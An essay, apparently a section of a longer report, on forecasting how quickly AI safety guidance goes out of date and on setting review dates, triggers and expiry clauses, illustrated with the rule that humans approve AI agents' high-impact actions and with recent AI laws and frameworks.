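Generality helps some guidance last. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, organise their review around the stages of ISO's 2018 general standard for managing risk. They find that most AI-specific standards, including two from 2023, were designed for narrow systems and not for models that can attempt almost any task. The older standard still applies because it sets out how organisations should identify, analyse and reduce their risks without specifying what those risks are, but this leaves most of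 the difficult decisions to the reader.

Advice on securing model weights has the least public evidence behind it. A successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet, and a developer might never notice the copy. We therefore can't tell from the absence of a known disaster whether current protections work, or whether anyone capable has tried to get past them. The basic advice is probably sound, because someone who steals a model can run it without any of the developer's monitoring. But the details have already changed. In 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers it tries to stop.

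## Working out the expected shelf life of a recommendation

Someone who publishes advice about AI today can't wait years to see how long it lasts, but they can estimate this by starting with the failure rate of older advice and adjusting it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a similar approach to planning in 1979. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) explains their method, now called reference class forecasting. Forecasters look at how a group of similar projects turned out, then move their best guess toward the group's average and widen the range around it.

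Kahneman used to illustrate the value of estimating from similar past cases with the story of a team he had joined to write a school curriculum. The members expected to finish within two and a half years, but one of them then recalled that similar teams had taken seven to ten years, if they finished at all. The team took eight years.

Applying the method to a recommendation takes five steps. The example is security advice about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

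### Step 1: Write down what the advice assumes

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on AI agents together with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, they advised organisations to keep human approval for high-impact actions. That advice makes at least four assumptions:

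- Someone can tell in advance which actions are high-impact.
- The agent can't act without approval.
- The person approving an action understands the request and pays attention to it.
- A person catches more bad actions than an automated check would.

There is already evidence against the last two for a broader version of the rule. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this "a safe default" in March 2026. But its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users were approving 97% of requests, and automated checks had done at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. Anthropic made the automated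 checks the default on most of its plans.

The 97% figure is ambiguous, because most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands that deserved approval. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer automated checks, which let its agents work for longer without interruption. The six agencies recommend approval only for high-impact actions, which should be rare enough for people to consider properly. This evidence therefore doesn't refute their recommendation, but the recommendation depends heavily on organisations keeping the list of high-impact actions short.

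### Step 2: Choose the event to predict

A forecaster could predict when the agencies will next revise the text, when new evidence will justify an update, or when the advice will be reversed. These events can be years apart, and one can happen without the others.

The agencies also expect this guidance to become outdated. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* reports that organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, testing methods and standards mature. If the agencies relax the human approval rule because automated checks have improved, that will be a replacement. It would be a reversal only if human approval turned out to be no better than doing less.

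A company deciding whether to build its procedures around the advice mainly needs to know how soon it may have to change them, so it is most useful to forecast when the advice will need updating. The forecast should be specific enough to check later. For example, it could give the chance that, by 1 May 2028, at least two of three named reviewers will agree that published evidence justifies changing who approves actions, which actions need approval, or how strongly the agencies insist on approval. The forecaster should name the reviewers in advance, because the experts in the Spanish guideline study agreed only slightly more often than chance about which new studies mattered.

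### Step 3: Borrow rates from several reference classes

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a rate. Trying several is worthwhile, and the most accurate forecasters in tournaments tend to mention more reference classes when they explain their reasoning.

Researchers report their results in different forms, but three formulas convert most of them into a yearly rate, λ:

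λ = −ln(share still valid after t years) / t

λ = ln 2 / median life in years

λ = failures / recommendation-years observed

A recommendation-year is one recommendation watched for one year while it is still valid. If recommendations become invalid at a constant rate of λ per recommendation-year, the share still valid after two years is exp(−2λ).

Ruchon found that 34 of 408 primary-care trial findings from 2002 to 2005 had been reversed by 2019, after about 15.5 years on average. The yearly rate is

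−ln(1 − 34/408) / 15.5 ≈ 0.006

The same formula gives the 6% a year for the Spanish guidelines.

*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* gives a median of 739 days, or 2.02 years, so the rate is

0.693 / 2.02 ≈ 0.34

| Reference class | Event counted | Yearly rate | Still valid after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-care trial findings (Ruchon) | Reversal | 0.6% | 99% |
| Spanish national guidelines | New evidence that could justify an update | 6% | 89% |
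| COVID-19 guidelines (*Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*) | Any revision or withdrawal | 34% | About 50% |

The highest rate in the table is more than 50 times the lowest, but much of that spread comes from which event is counted. In the Spanish sample, the rate is 6% for needed updates but about 0.25% for reversals. Reversal rates are also fairly similar across the two kinds of medical advice, at about 0.25% for the Spanish recommendations and 0.6% for the primary-care findings. Choosing the wrong event can therefore easily cause a larger forecasting error than choosing a slightly unsuitable field.

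The conversions are also approximate. The Spanish team found that 85.7% of recommendations were still valid after two years, somewhat fewer than the constant-rate formula predicts. For the COVID-19 study, the two formulas give quite different rates. Dividing its 954 endings by about 1,690 recommendation-years gives 56% a year, which would leave only 32% of recommendations in force after two years. The lower rate, calculated from the median, fits the two-year point better because the median was day 739, just over two years. But it would be a poor guide soon afterwards, because the share still in force fell from 50% to 25% in the next six weeks.

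Some well-known results can't be converted to a yearly rate. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that 24% of trials of existing practices led to a reversal, but converting that per-trial rate to a yearly one would require knowing how often researchers test each practice.

For the human-approval rule, the best starting point is the Spanish 6%, because it counts needed updates.

### Step 4: Combine the borrowed rate with the field's own record

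As a track record for AI guidance accumulates, it should gradually replace the borrowed rate. The gamma-Poisson update is a simple statistical method for doing this. The Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a given time at a steady rate, and the gamma distribution describes uncertainty about that rate.

The forecaster starts by writing the borrowed rate as a small imaginary record of a failures in b recommendation-years, so the rate is a/b. After observing k real failures in n recommendation-years, the forecaster adds the two records together:

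new rate = (a + k) / (b + n)

The following numbers are invented. To represent the borrowed 6%, let a = 0.6 and b = 10. Suppose a team then watches a set of recommendations about AI agents for a total of 27 recommendation-years, during which three need updating. The new rate is

(0.6 + 3) / (10 + 27) = 3.6 / 37 ≈ 0.097

or about 10% a year. The expected share still valid after two years falls from 89% to 82%. The AI record alone would give 3/27, or 11%, and the combined estimate is close to that because 27 of the 37 recommendation-years come from AI. It is still uncertain, because three failures are very few. On these invented numbers, there is an 80% chance that the true rate is between about 4% and 17%.

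The value of b determines how quickly new evidence outweighs the borrowed rate. The Spanish study found 25 failures in roughly 400 recommendation-years. Using that whole record as the starting point would give 28/427, or 6.6%, and the AI failures would hardly change the estimate. Setting b at 10 gives 40 recommendation-years of medical evidence the same weight as one recommendation-year of AI evidence. This discount is a judgement, so a forecaster should publish it and show how the estimate changes with a different one.

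If no reference class seems suitable, a forecaster can use the failure-rate formula that NASA's Tim Adams recommends in *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate* (2017). It adds half a failure to the count and divides by the time observed. For the invented AI record, this gives 3.5/27, or 13%. If the record had no failures, the formula would give 1.9%, which is more sensible than concluding that the advice can never fail.

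### Step 5: Adjust the rate and report a range

The borrowed rate describes average advice, so a forecaster may need to adjust it for the evidence behind a particular recommendation, the number of assumptions it relies on and the pace of research.

The medical studies have conflicting results on whether advice based on opinion changes sooner than advice based on stronger evidence. Weak evidence is therefore a better reason to widen the estimated range for a recommendation's shelf life than to assume a higher rate of change.

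There is clearer evidence that the pace of research matters. Most of the outdated recommendations in the Spanish study were on heavily researched topics. If such topics made up about half of the sample, their recommendations went out of date at roughly 1.5 times the average rate. Research on AI agents is moving quickly, so it seems reasonable to raise the rate for the human-approval rule from 10% to 15%.

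The assumptions from step 1 provide a check on this figure. When a recommendation fails as soon as any one of its assumptions fails, and they fail independently, their yearly rates add up:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₘ

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly failure rates are 2% for identifying high-impact actions, 3% for preventing agents from acting without approval, 5% for the approver's attention and 8% for people outperforming automated checks. The total is 18%. If the assumptions always failed together, the combined rate would be 8%, the rate for the weakest one. The estimate of 15% is between these two figures. Adding the 18% to the 15% would count the same risks twice.

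Specialists will often want to adjust the result further, which may or may not improve it. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about slow, rare political changes over the next five, ten and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where expertise gave no advantage. It isn't yet clear whether AI experts are good at predicting how long their own advice will last, so large adjustments need a stated reason. A two-year forecast also deserves more trust than a ten-year one.

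A reasonable range for the rate at which the human-approval rule will need updating is 6% to 30% a year. The lower end is the unadjusted borrowed rate, and the upper end is close to the rate at which NICE revised its pandemic advice. The rule then has a 55% to 89% chance of lasting two years without needing an update, with a central estimate of 74%. Because the AI record in step 4 was invented, the central figure only illustrates the method.

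The chance of a reversal is much lower. At the primary-care rate it would be about 1% over two years, and even at five times that rate it would be about 6%. A company can therefore adopt the rule with some confidence that it isn't a mistake, but should expect the details to change.

### How much depends on the reference class

Every recommendation belongs to many classes, and each class may have a different failure rate. The human-approval rule, for example, is security advice, government advice, advice about AI and advice that relies on people's attention. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty, now called the reference class problem, in 1949.

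*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with Alfred, one of 1,000 people at a rodeo. Only ten of them paid to get in. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he got in without paying seems to be 99% if he is treated as a member of the crowd, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian.

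In this example, Alfred must have paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them was both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both. Real statistics rarely give such a definite answer, but we can learn more from several classes together than from the best one alone.

Choosing a narrower reference class doesn't necessarily help. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) explains that the cases should resemble the one being forecast, but that requiring a close match can leave too few of them. It quotes Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's remark that finding the right class "involves both art and science".

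Reversal rates estimated from a narrow class of findings can be unstable, as Ruchon's data show. Excluding unclear cases, two of the 114 trial findings from 2002 had been reversed by 2019, compared with ten of the 79 from 2005. The yearly rates are about 0.1% and 1%, so a forecaster's estimate could differ tenfold depending on which year they chose. The older findings had longer to fail, yet a smaller share did, so Ruchon thinks the difference is probably due to chance. The combined rate of 0.6% is safer to use.

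Legal scholars have looked for a more systematic way to choose a reference class, because courts face the same problem with statistical evidence. Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, proposed using model selection methods from statistics. These methods score a model higher for fitting past cases and lower for unnecessary detail, so they select a narrow class only if it improves predictions enough to justify the smaller sample. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, responded with an example well known in AI research. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Franklin proposed feature selection methods, which search for the features of a case that help predict its outcome. Both proposals need plenty of past cases with known outcomes, which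 AI guidance doesn't have yet.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) offers a more radical response, arguing that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities with models. On this view, a forecaster needn't find the class that gives the one true probability for the human-approval rule. That may be philosophically right, but a company given estimates of 50% and 99% still has to decide which model to trust.

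Roth and Tolbert offer a more practical approach, making many forecasts at once. They accept that data can't settle the probability for a single case. But when two models give conflicting forecasts for a large group of cases, the outcomes will show that at least one is wrong.

One forecaster might think AI recommendations go out of date at a rate of 6% a year, and another might think 34%. If a single recommendation is still valid after a year, they learn very little, because the first forecaster gave this a 94% chance and the second gave it 71%. If they watch 100 recommendations, the first expects about six to fail in the first year and the second expects about 29. Eight failures would nearly rule out the higher rate, as long as the recommendations fail independently. Publishers should therefore forecast whole sets of recommendations and keep the results, even if readers care about only one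 of them.

### Few tests and undetected errors

AI guidance has had few decisive tests. Digital Watch reports that the six agencies themselves called for more research and for evaluations designed for agents.

Because of this lack of testing, the update in step 4 can overstate how durable recommendations are. If none of the invented AI recommendations had failed in 27 recommendation-years, the estimated rate would have dropped from 6% to 0.6/37, or 1.6%. But if researchers had seriously tested the recommendations in only five of those years, the other 22 would provide almost no information. Leaving them out gives 0.6/15, or 4%. Forecasters should count only the time during which someone would probably have discovered a failure.

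People also miss failures when they look for them. Ruchon spent at most 15 minutes per trial finding searching for newer evidence. Two doctors then rated each finding. They initially disagreed about 67 of the 408, including 21 of the 34 eventually classified as reversed.

Those disagreements allow a rough estimate of how many reversals both doctors missed. If each of the 21 disputed reversals was spotted by one doctor and missed by the other, the two agreed on 13 and each found about 23 or 24, so each found about 55% of the other's. Two independent reviewers with that success rate would together find about 80% of all reversals, so the true number would be 42 or 43 instead of 34, and the yearly rate would rise from 0.6% to about 0.7%. That estimate is probably still too low, because two doctors who read the same summary are likely to miss the same things, and neither can spot an error that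 no study has exposed.

The corrected rate is the observed rate divided by the share of failures that people detect. If they detect only half, an observed rate of 10% a year becomes 20%, and the share of recommendations still valid after two years falls from 82% to 67%. A publisher can't know exactly what share of failures people detect, but can estimate it roughly by having two people review the same recommendations separately.

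### When many recommendations fail together

The gamma-Poisson update assumes that recommendations fail one at a time, but in AI, one new capability could invalidate many at once. For instance, when models became too capable for METR's set of tasks to measure their limits, every safety argument that relied on those tasks for this purpose became weaker at the same time.

Suppose a publisher has 20 recommendations, each with a 10% chance of failing in any year. On average, two will fail each year. If they fail independently, the chance of ten or more failing in the same year is less than one in 100,000. But if all 20 depend on one assumption, such as that people can follow what agents are doing, there is a 10% chance each year that all 20 will fail together, and otherwise none will.

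When 20 recommendations rest on one shared assumption, a good record is much less reassuring than it looks. If the true failure rate is 10% a year, the assumption has a 73% chance of surviving three years, which would give the publisher 60 recommendation-years without a failure. Updating the borrowed 6% on that record gives 0.6/70, or less than 1% a year. This estimate is far too low because it counts the 20 recommendations separately when they all depend on one assumption. Counting three assumption-years instead gives 0.6/13, or nearly 5%, which is still too low but much closer.

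Before using the formula, a publisher should therefore group recommendations by shared assumption and count each group once. The groups will sometimes overlap, and people may not notice a shared assumption until it fails. So the range for a whole set of AI recommendations should be wider than one based only on its past record, and should include a small chance that most of them need replacing in the same year.

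## Setting review dates and triggers

A publisher that has estimated how quickly its advice becomes outdated can use the estimate to decide when to review the advice. It can set a review date, name events that trigger an early review, monitor the evidence continually, or let the advice expire unless someone renews it. These options differ in the resources they require and in how they can fail.

### Fixed review dates

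A publisher that sets a fixed review date promises to re-examine its guidance by that day. The date is easy to plan for, and anyone can see if the publisher misses it.

A thorough check takes a lot of work. The Spanish team spent 1,171 hours on four guidelines, or about 293 hours per guideline and 47 per outdated recommendation found. It spent nearly half of that time sifting the search results and matching the useful ones to recommendations.

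Rewriting guidance can take far longer than checking it. NIST (2025) spent almost four of the eight years between editions of its login rules working on the one that banned forced password changes. It published two drafts and received nearly 6,000 comments. But shortening consultation can let mistakes through. NICE consulted for only seven hours on its first COVID-19 guidelines and had to correct its advice on frailty within five days.

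A fixed date can also fall at a bad time. Under the European Commission's *Article 112*, the review clause of the EU's AI Act, the Commission must assess every year whether to change the Act's list of banned AI practices and its list of high-risk uses, such as scanning job applications. The first assessment, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

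The assessment was late, and by then much of its evidence was about a year old. The Commission had consulted national governments in May and June 2025, and the database searches it cites for AI incidents stop at 27 May 2025. Most of the governments saw no need for changes yet, largely because it was too early for them to have much experience to go on. The bans had applied only since February 2025, nobody could enforce them yet, and the high-risk rules did not apply at all.

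### Triggers

A trigger is an event, named in advance, that starts a review before the scheduled date. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* lists the kinds of trigger that NICE used, including a new study that could affect a recommendation, a change in policy or law, the withdrawal of a drug, and data showing a large rise or fall in hospital admissions from the disease.

Somebody has to watch for these events. NICE's staff ran weekly searches, checked on unfinished trials every month and talked to committee members about what was happening in hospitals. They took an average of 29 days to publish an update. That figure may leave out the time NICE spent deciding whether to act, because the study's table counts from the first trigger but its text counts from the decision to act. Updates to drug advice took 23 days and updates to diagnosis advice took 42. NICE could work this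 fast because it had a panel of experts on call and reused data that other organisations had collected.

Broad triggers produce many false alarms. In the Spanish exercise, 187 of the 249 recommendations had at least one relevant new trial or review within about four years, but only 22% of the recommendations in the sample needed an update. A trigger set at "any relevant new study" would have started reviews of three quarters of the advice, and most of those reviews would have led to no update. A narrower trigger, such as "a study that could change the advice", would cause fewer false alarms if people could agree on which studies qualify, but the Spanish experts mostly couldn't.

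The best triggers are events that two people would recognise without discussion, such as a drug being withdrawn from the market. An AI company can check its records to see whether a model has passed a named test, or whether an agent has acted on a computer outside its test environment.

A list of triggers fails when it leaves out the important event. Patients and campaigners pointed out the problem with the frailty scale, which NICE's weekly searches would not have revealed. The list should therefore include a way for outsiders to start a review.

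Review triggers also fail when they don't require any action after the event. OpenAI changed some of its practices immediately after the Hugging Face breach, but outsiders would have known when to expect the remaining changes if there had been a deadline for its rewritten framework.

### Living guidelines

Living guidelines combine triggers with frequent searches for evidence. In *What could health technology assessment learn from living clinical practice guidelines?*, Cheyne, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) draw on their experience of running such guidelines in Australia. They reserve the method for questions that matter to doctors or policymakers, where the evidence is uncertain and more is likely to arrive soon. Guideline teams searched daily at the height of the pandemic, but search every three months for evidence on stroke.

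The method needs continuing funds and a standing panel that can meet whenever evidence arrives. Screening alone can be a large job. At the Spanish team's pace of about 69 results an hour, one person working full time would have needed nearly three years, or about 4,700 hours, to get through the 322,789 studies that NICE screened for its COVID-19 guidelines.

Cheyne and colleagues also say that panel members are more willing to make recommendations on uncertain evidence when they know they can revisit a decision within weeks or months. Doctors then get advice sooner, but more of it will probably turn out to be wrong. So a living guideline may be revised more often than an ordinary one partly because its panel is bolder.

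Updates can also come too fast for people to follow. Hospitals have to rewrite their procedures after each change, and Cheyne and colleagues warn that this limits how often revisions are useful. Companies that build on AI safety frameworks have the same difficulty. One that based a procedure on Anthropic's policy in February 2026 had four new versions to check by 8 July.

A living guideline can stop being updated without any visible sign. If funding runs out, the text stays on the website and looks as current as before. An easy remedy is to print the date of the latest literature search beside each recommendation.

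### Expiry clauses

Under an expiry clause, guidance lapses on a set date unless someone renews it, which forces a decision about whether to keep it. Even advice that nobody doubts has to be renewed each time, and long-term planning becomes harder for everyone who follows the guidance. The clause fails when a busy publisher lets a sound rule lapse or renews everything without reviewing it.

Some legal powers with expiry dates renew automatically unless someone objects, so without an objection they continue much as they would with no expiry date. The AI Act lets the European Commission change certain details of the law on its own for five years from August 2024. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment to the Act, this power continues for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects at least three months before the end.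 The Commission must report on the power nine months before it runs out, so both bodies will have a report to consider before the deadline for objecting.

Whether guidance should lapse or continue by default depends on how likely it is to be stale. Let p be the chance that it is stale on the expiry date. Keeping it without a review costs p times the harm of stale advice, and dropping it costs 1 − p times the harm of losing sound advice. Dropping it is better only if

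harm of stale advice / harm of losing sound advice > (1 − p) / p

Advice that fails at 6% a year has about a 10% chance of being stale after 1.8 years. Letting it lapse then makes sense only if keeping stale advice is at least about nine times as harmful as losing sound advice. Advice that fails at 34% a year has an 82% chance of being stale after five years, and letting it lapse is better unless losing sound advice is more than four times as harmful as keeping stale advice.

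Automatic expiry suits emergency measures well. NICE's pandemic advice to limit transplant services was bound to become harmful once the emergency passed, and a hospital would have lost little if the advice had lapsed. Expiry is riskier for most AI safety rules, because a lapse could leave a dangerous system with no safeguard until a committee meets.

### How often to review

Reviewing advice more often costs more but leaves stale advice in place for less time. Suppose a review costs c, stale advice costs h a year, and advice goes stale at a constant hazard rate λ. A publisher that reviews its advice every T years spends c/T a year on reviews.

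The chance that the advice fails between two reviews is about λT. The failure is equally likely to come early or late, so on average it happens halfway through and the advice stays stale for the remaining T/2 years. The expected harm between two reviews is therefore λT × T/2 × h, and dividing by T gives the harm per year. The total yearly cost is about

c/T + λhT/2

As T grows, the cost of reviews falls and the harm from stale advice rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

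T = √(2c/(λh))

If a year of stale advice costs ten times as much as a review, then h = 10c. The Spanish rate of 6% a year gives an interval of √(2/0.6), or about 1.8 years. The pandemic rate of 34% gives √(2/3.4), or about 0.8 years.

Advice that fails almost six times as fast needs reviewing only about 2.4 times as often, because the review frequency scales with the square root of the failure rate. A longer interval gives the advice more time to fail and leaves each failure undiscovered for longer, so doubling the interval quadruples the expected harm between reviews. A small change in the interval T therefore makes up for a large change in the failure rate λ.

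This means a publisher can choose a sensible review date long before it has a good estimate of the failure rate, λ. If its estimate is wrong by a factor of four, its review interval will be wrong by a factor of two, which raises the total cost by only 25%. For the rule that people must approve an AI agent's high-impact actions, the plausible range for λ was 6% to 30% a year. With h = 10c, reviewing that rule every 14 months costs at most about 10% more than the best interval for any rate in that range.

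How often to review guidance depends as much on the effort required as on the failure rate. The Spanish team suggested looking for new evidence every six to twelve months. At a failure rate of 6%, even a yearly check is worthwhile only if the harm from a year of stale advice outweighs the effort of the check by about 33 to 1. That seems unlikely for a check that takes 293 hours per guideline, but quite possible for a search that takes a day.

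### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation treats λT as the chance of failure, which is accurate only when that chance is small. For a constant hazard rate, the exact best interval satisfies

1 − (1 + λT) × exp(−λT) = λc/h

This gives 1.9 years instead of 1.8 for the Spanish rate, and 0.84 instead of 0.77 for the pandemic rate, so the simple formula is close in both cases. It is inaccurate when stale advice does little harm. If the harm from a year of stale advice is no greater than the cost of one review, the pandemic rate gives 2.4 years by the simple formula and 3.6 by the exact one. The left-hand side is always below 1, so if λc is as large as h, no interval works and regular reviews cost more than the harm they prevent.

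A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the publisher corrects stale advice on the day of the review. If the correction takes another L years, each failure lasts about T/2 + L. A 29-day correction, like NICE's, would add almost nothing. A publisher that reviewed its advice every 1.8 years but took as long as NIST to rewrite it would need 0.9 years on average to discover a failure and almost four more to correct it. Halving the rewriting time would save about two years, compared with less than half a year from halving the review interval. NIST was revising four volumes, most of which had nothing to do with password changes, so a publisher in its position would do better to correct single recommendations between editions.

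Reviewers also miss some failures. If each review has a 50% chance of detecting a failure, including one that earlier reviews missed, the average failure lasts 1.5 review intervals instead of 0.5. The best interval then shrinks by a factor of √3, from 1.8 years to a little over one year.

Triggers allow more time between regular reviews. If they catch three quarters of failures promptly, regular reviews have to deal only with the remaining quarter, and the best interval doubles to about 3.7 years. But a publisher should lengthen the interval only after it has seen its triggers work, because unreliable triggers can be worse than none if people stop checking for themselves.

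The rate at which guidance goes out of date may also change. The guidelines that Shekelle's and Alderson's teams tracked seemed to go out of date faster as they aged, which would call for shorter intervals between later reviews. In AI, a new model may undermine several rules within a week.

The yearly harm from an outdated rule, h, is the hardest number to estimate. An outdated password rule wastes a little of everyone's time every day, so its yearly harm is fairly steady. An outdated test for dangerous abilities may do no harm for years and then let through a model that does enormous damage. That harm still has a yearly average in principle, but nobody can estimate it well. For such rules, a publisher should rely more on triggers tied to the rule's assumptions and use the formula mainly to set the longest review interval it would accept.

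### Review dates in AI rules

Several AI laws and frameworks now set review dates, mostly after one year or about five years. The shorter periods generally apply to documents that AI developers write for themselves.

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 has the same yearly review and 30-day deadline and generally follows the California and New York laws. The main difference is that Illinois also requires independent audits. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's RAISE Act, but its framework and audit duties start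 a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, combines a review date with a trigger. Developers that sign it promise to reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think one is no longer adequate.

Standards, government guidance and laws have longer review cycles than those frameworks. ISO reviews its standards every five years. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, in January 2023 and expected to hold a formal review by 2028. The European Commission must evaluate the whole AI Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that.

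The White House accord has start dates but no published date for a later review. Six companies signed these voluntary commitments in September 2026, without deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed in December. By 31 December, each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that these are the companies' own internal standards. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

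| Rule | Review dates | What can change without new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO standards | Every five years | The whole text, if ISO's members agree |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Formal review expected by 2028 | The whole text |
| EU AI Act | Bans and high-risk uses every year; the whole Act by August 2029, then every four years | High-risk uses within eight fixed areas, and the computing threshold, but not the bans |
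| EU code of practice | Developers' frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if in doubt | The code and the frameworks |
| California SB 53 | Frameworks every year; official advice on definitions every year from 2027 | The frameworks, but not the definitions |
| New York RAISE Act | Broadly similar, from January 2027 | The frameworks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frameworks and outside audits every year, from 2028 | The frameworks |
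| White House accord | First standards due by 31 January 2027; no published date for reviewing them | Everything |

A yearly review is reasonable for rules about current models because it falls between the two intervals that the formula gave for h = 10c. A five-year cycle is harder to defend. At a failure rate of 6% a year, the exact equation makes five years the best interval only if a year of stale guidance costs about 1.6 times as much as a review. At 34%, a year of stale guidance would have to cost less than a review. Stale guidance could have such a low relative cost for an international standard, because reviews involving many countries are expensive and a company that notices a stale clause may be able to work around it. This is less plausible for a rule that protects the public from a dangerous model.

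A yearly review requirement may also achieve less than it seems to, because a developer can review its framework without changing it, and the companies that revise most often already do so several times a year. The requirement to publish changes and the reasons for them within 30 days is probably more useful, because outsiders can use that record to estimate how long such rules last.

### Lasting aims and changeable details

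Laws change slowly, so there is a good case for using them to state lasting aims and leaving the details to documents that experts can revise quickly. For example, the 1985 password rules aimed to limit an attacker's guesses, and that aim has lasted for four decades, while the minimum password length has risen from four or six characters to fifteen.

The formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a law's aim fails at a rate of 1% a year and its details at 34%, again with h = 10c. The aim then needs a review about every 4.5 years and the details about every nine months. If both are in the same law, legislators must either review the aim about six times as often as necessary or wait about six times too long to review the details.

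Some parts of the AI Act are easier to change than others. The Commission can add a high-risk use through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Only new legislation can change the list of banned practices, so the Commission could not extend the bans itself when its first assessment found that they did not cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or explicit images of real people without their consent.

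Legislators closed at least part of the gap quickly because the Commission had already proposed an amendment in November 2025. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists a ban on explicit deepfakes among the amendment's main changes. The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, seven weeks after the assessment came out, and the new bans took effect on 2 December. Without a suitable bill already under discussion, the same change would probably have taken much longer.

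Setting a law's details separately adds the risk that they won't be ready in time. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support would be available.

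The more fundamental objection is that this arrangement gives power to people whom voters can't easily remove. Whoever sets the details may decide most of what the law does in practice. Under the American state laws, developers largely set those details, since they write the frameworks they must then follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House accord's terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

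Governments can also keep the details secret. Defense One (2026) reports that a presidential order in June 2026 gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for deciding which advanced models the government would oversee. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, writes that the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for those models in August but did not publish it. It argues that the framework amounts to a licensing system that Congress never explicitly authorised, because the government had already used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. The think tank opposes the administration politically, and "licensing" is its own term, but its complaint about secrecy is hard to dismiss because outsiders can't tell whether a rule they can't read is out of date.

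Some secrecy is reasonable. If a government publishes the questions in a test for dangerous abilities, developers can train models to pass or fail it. The government could still publish the test's purpose, who runs it and when they last checked that it works.

The European arrangement shows that rules can change quickly without losing accountability. Either Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, and either can revoke the Commission's power at any time. The Commission must also meet a stricter test to remove a high-risk use than to add one, because it has to show that removal wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. This test guards against industry pressure, but it rests on the assumption that stricter rules are safer, which people also made when they required a new password every 90 days.

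A law that delegates its details should specify which body may change them, how soon that body must respond to a trigger, and who can overrule it. The law should also require the body to publish each change with reasons. These arrangements don't depend on what current models can do, so they belong with the law's lasting aims.

### A sample review clause

The following clause is for a company that requires human approval of its AI agents' high-impact actions. The 14-month interval comes from the formula, and the 30-day limit for a decision is about how long NICE needed during the pandemic. The thresholds are only examples. To check whether they have been crossed, the company would occasionally mix harmless imitations of dangerous requests with the real ones and count how many the approvers catch.

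If nobody carries out the review, the rule stays in force, because after 14 months it is probably still sound and losing it could be dangerous. But the company cannot give its agents any new high-impact permissions until the review is complete, so staff who want more capable agents have a reason to get it done.

1. The head of security owns this rule. If that post is vacant, the chief executive owns it.
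2. The owner will complete a review by 1 March 2028, and at least every 14 months after that.
3. The owner will start a review within seven days if any of these events occurs:
   - an agent takes a high-impact action without approval;
   - approvers miss more than one in ten test requests in any quarter;
   - automated checks catch more test requests than approvers do for two quarters in a row;
   - a government agency whose advice the rule follows changes that advice;
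   - two employees outside the security team ask for a review in writing.
4. Within 30 days of starting a review, the owner will publish a decision to keep, change or withdraw the rule, with reasons and the date of the latest evidence considered.
5. If the owner misses a deadline, the rule stays in force and the company marks it as overdue wherever it appears. The company will give agents no new high-impact permissions until the owner publishes a decision.

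## Withdrawing old rules and checking that a change is a correction

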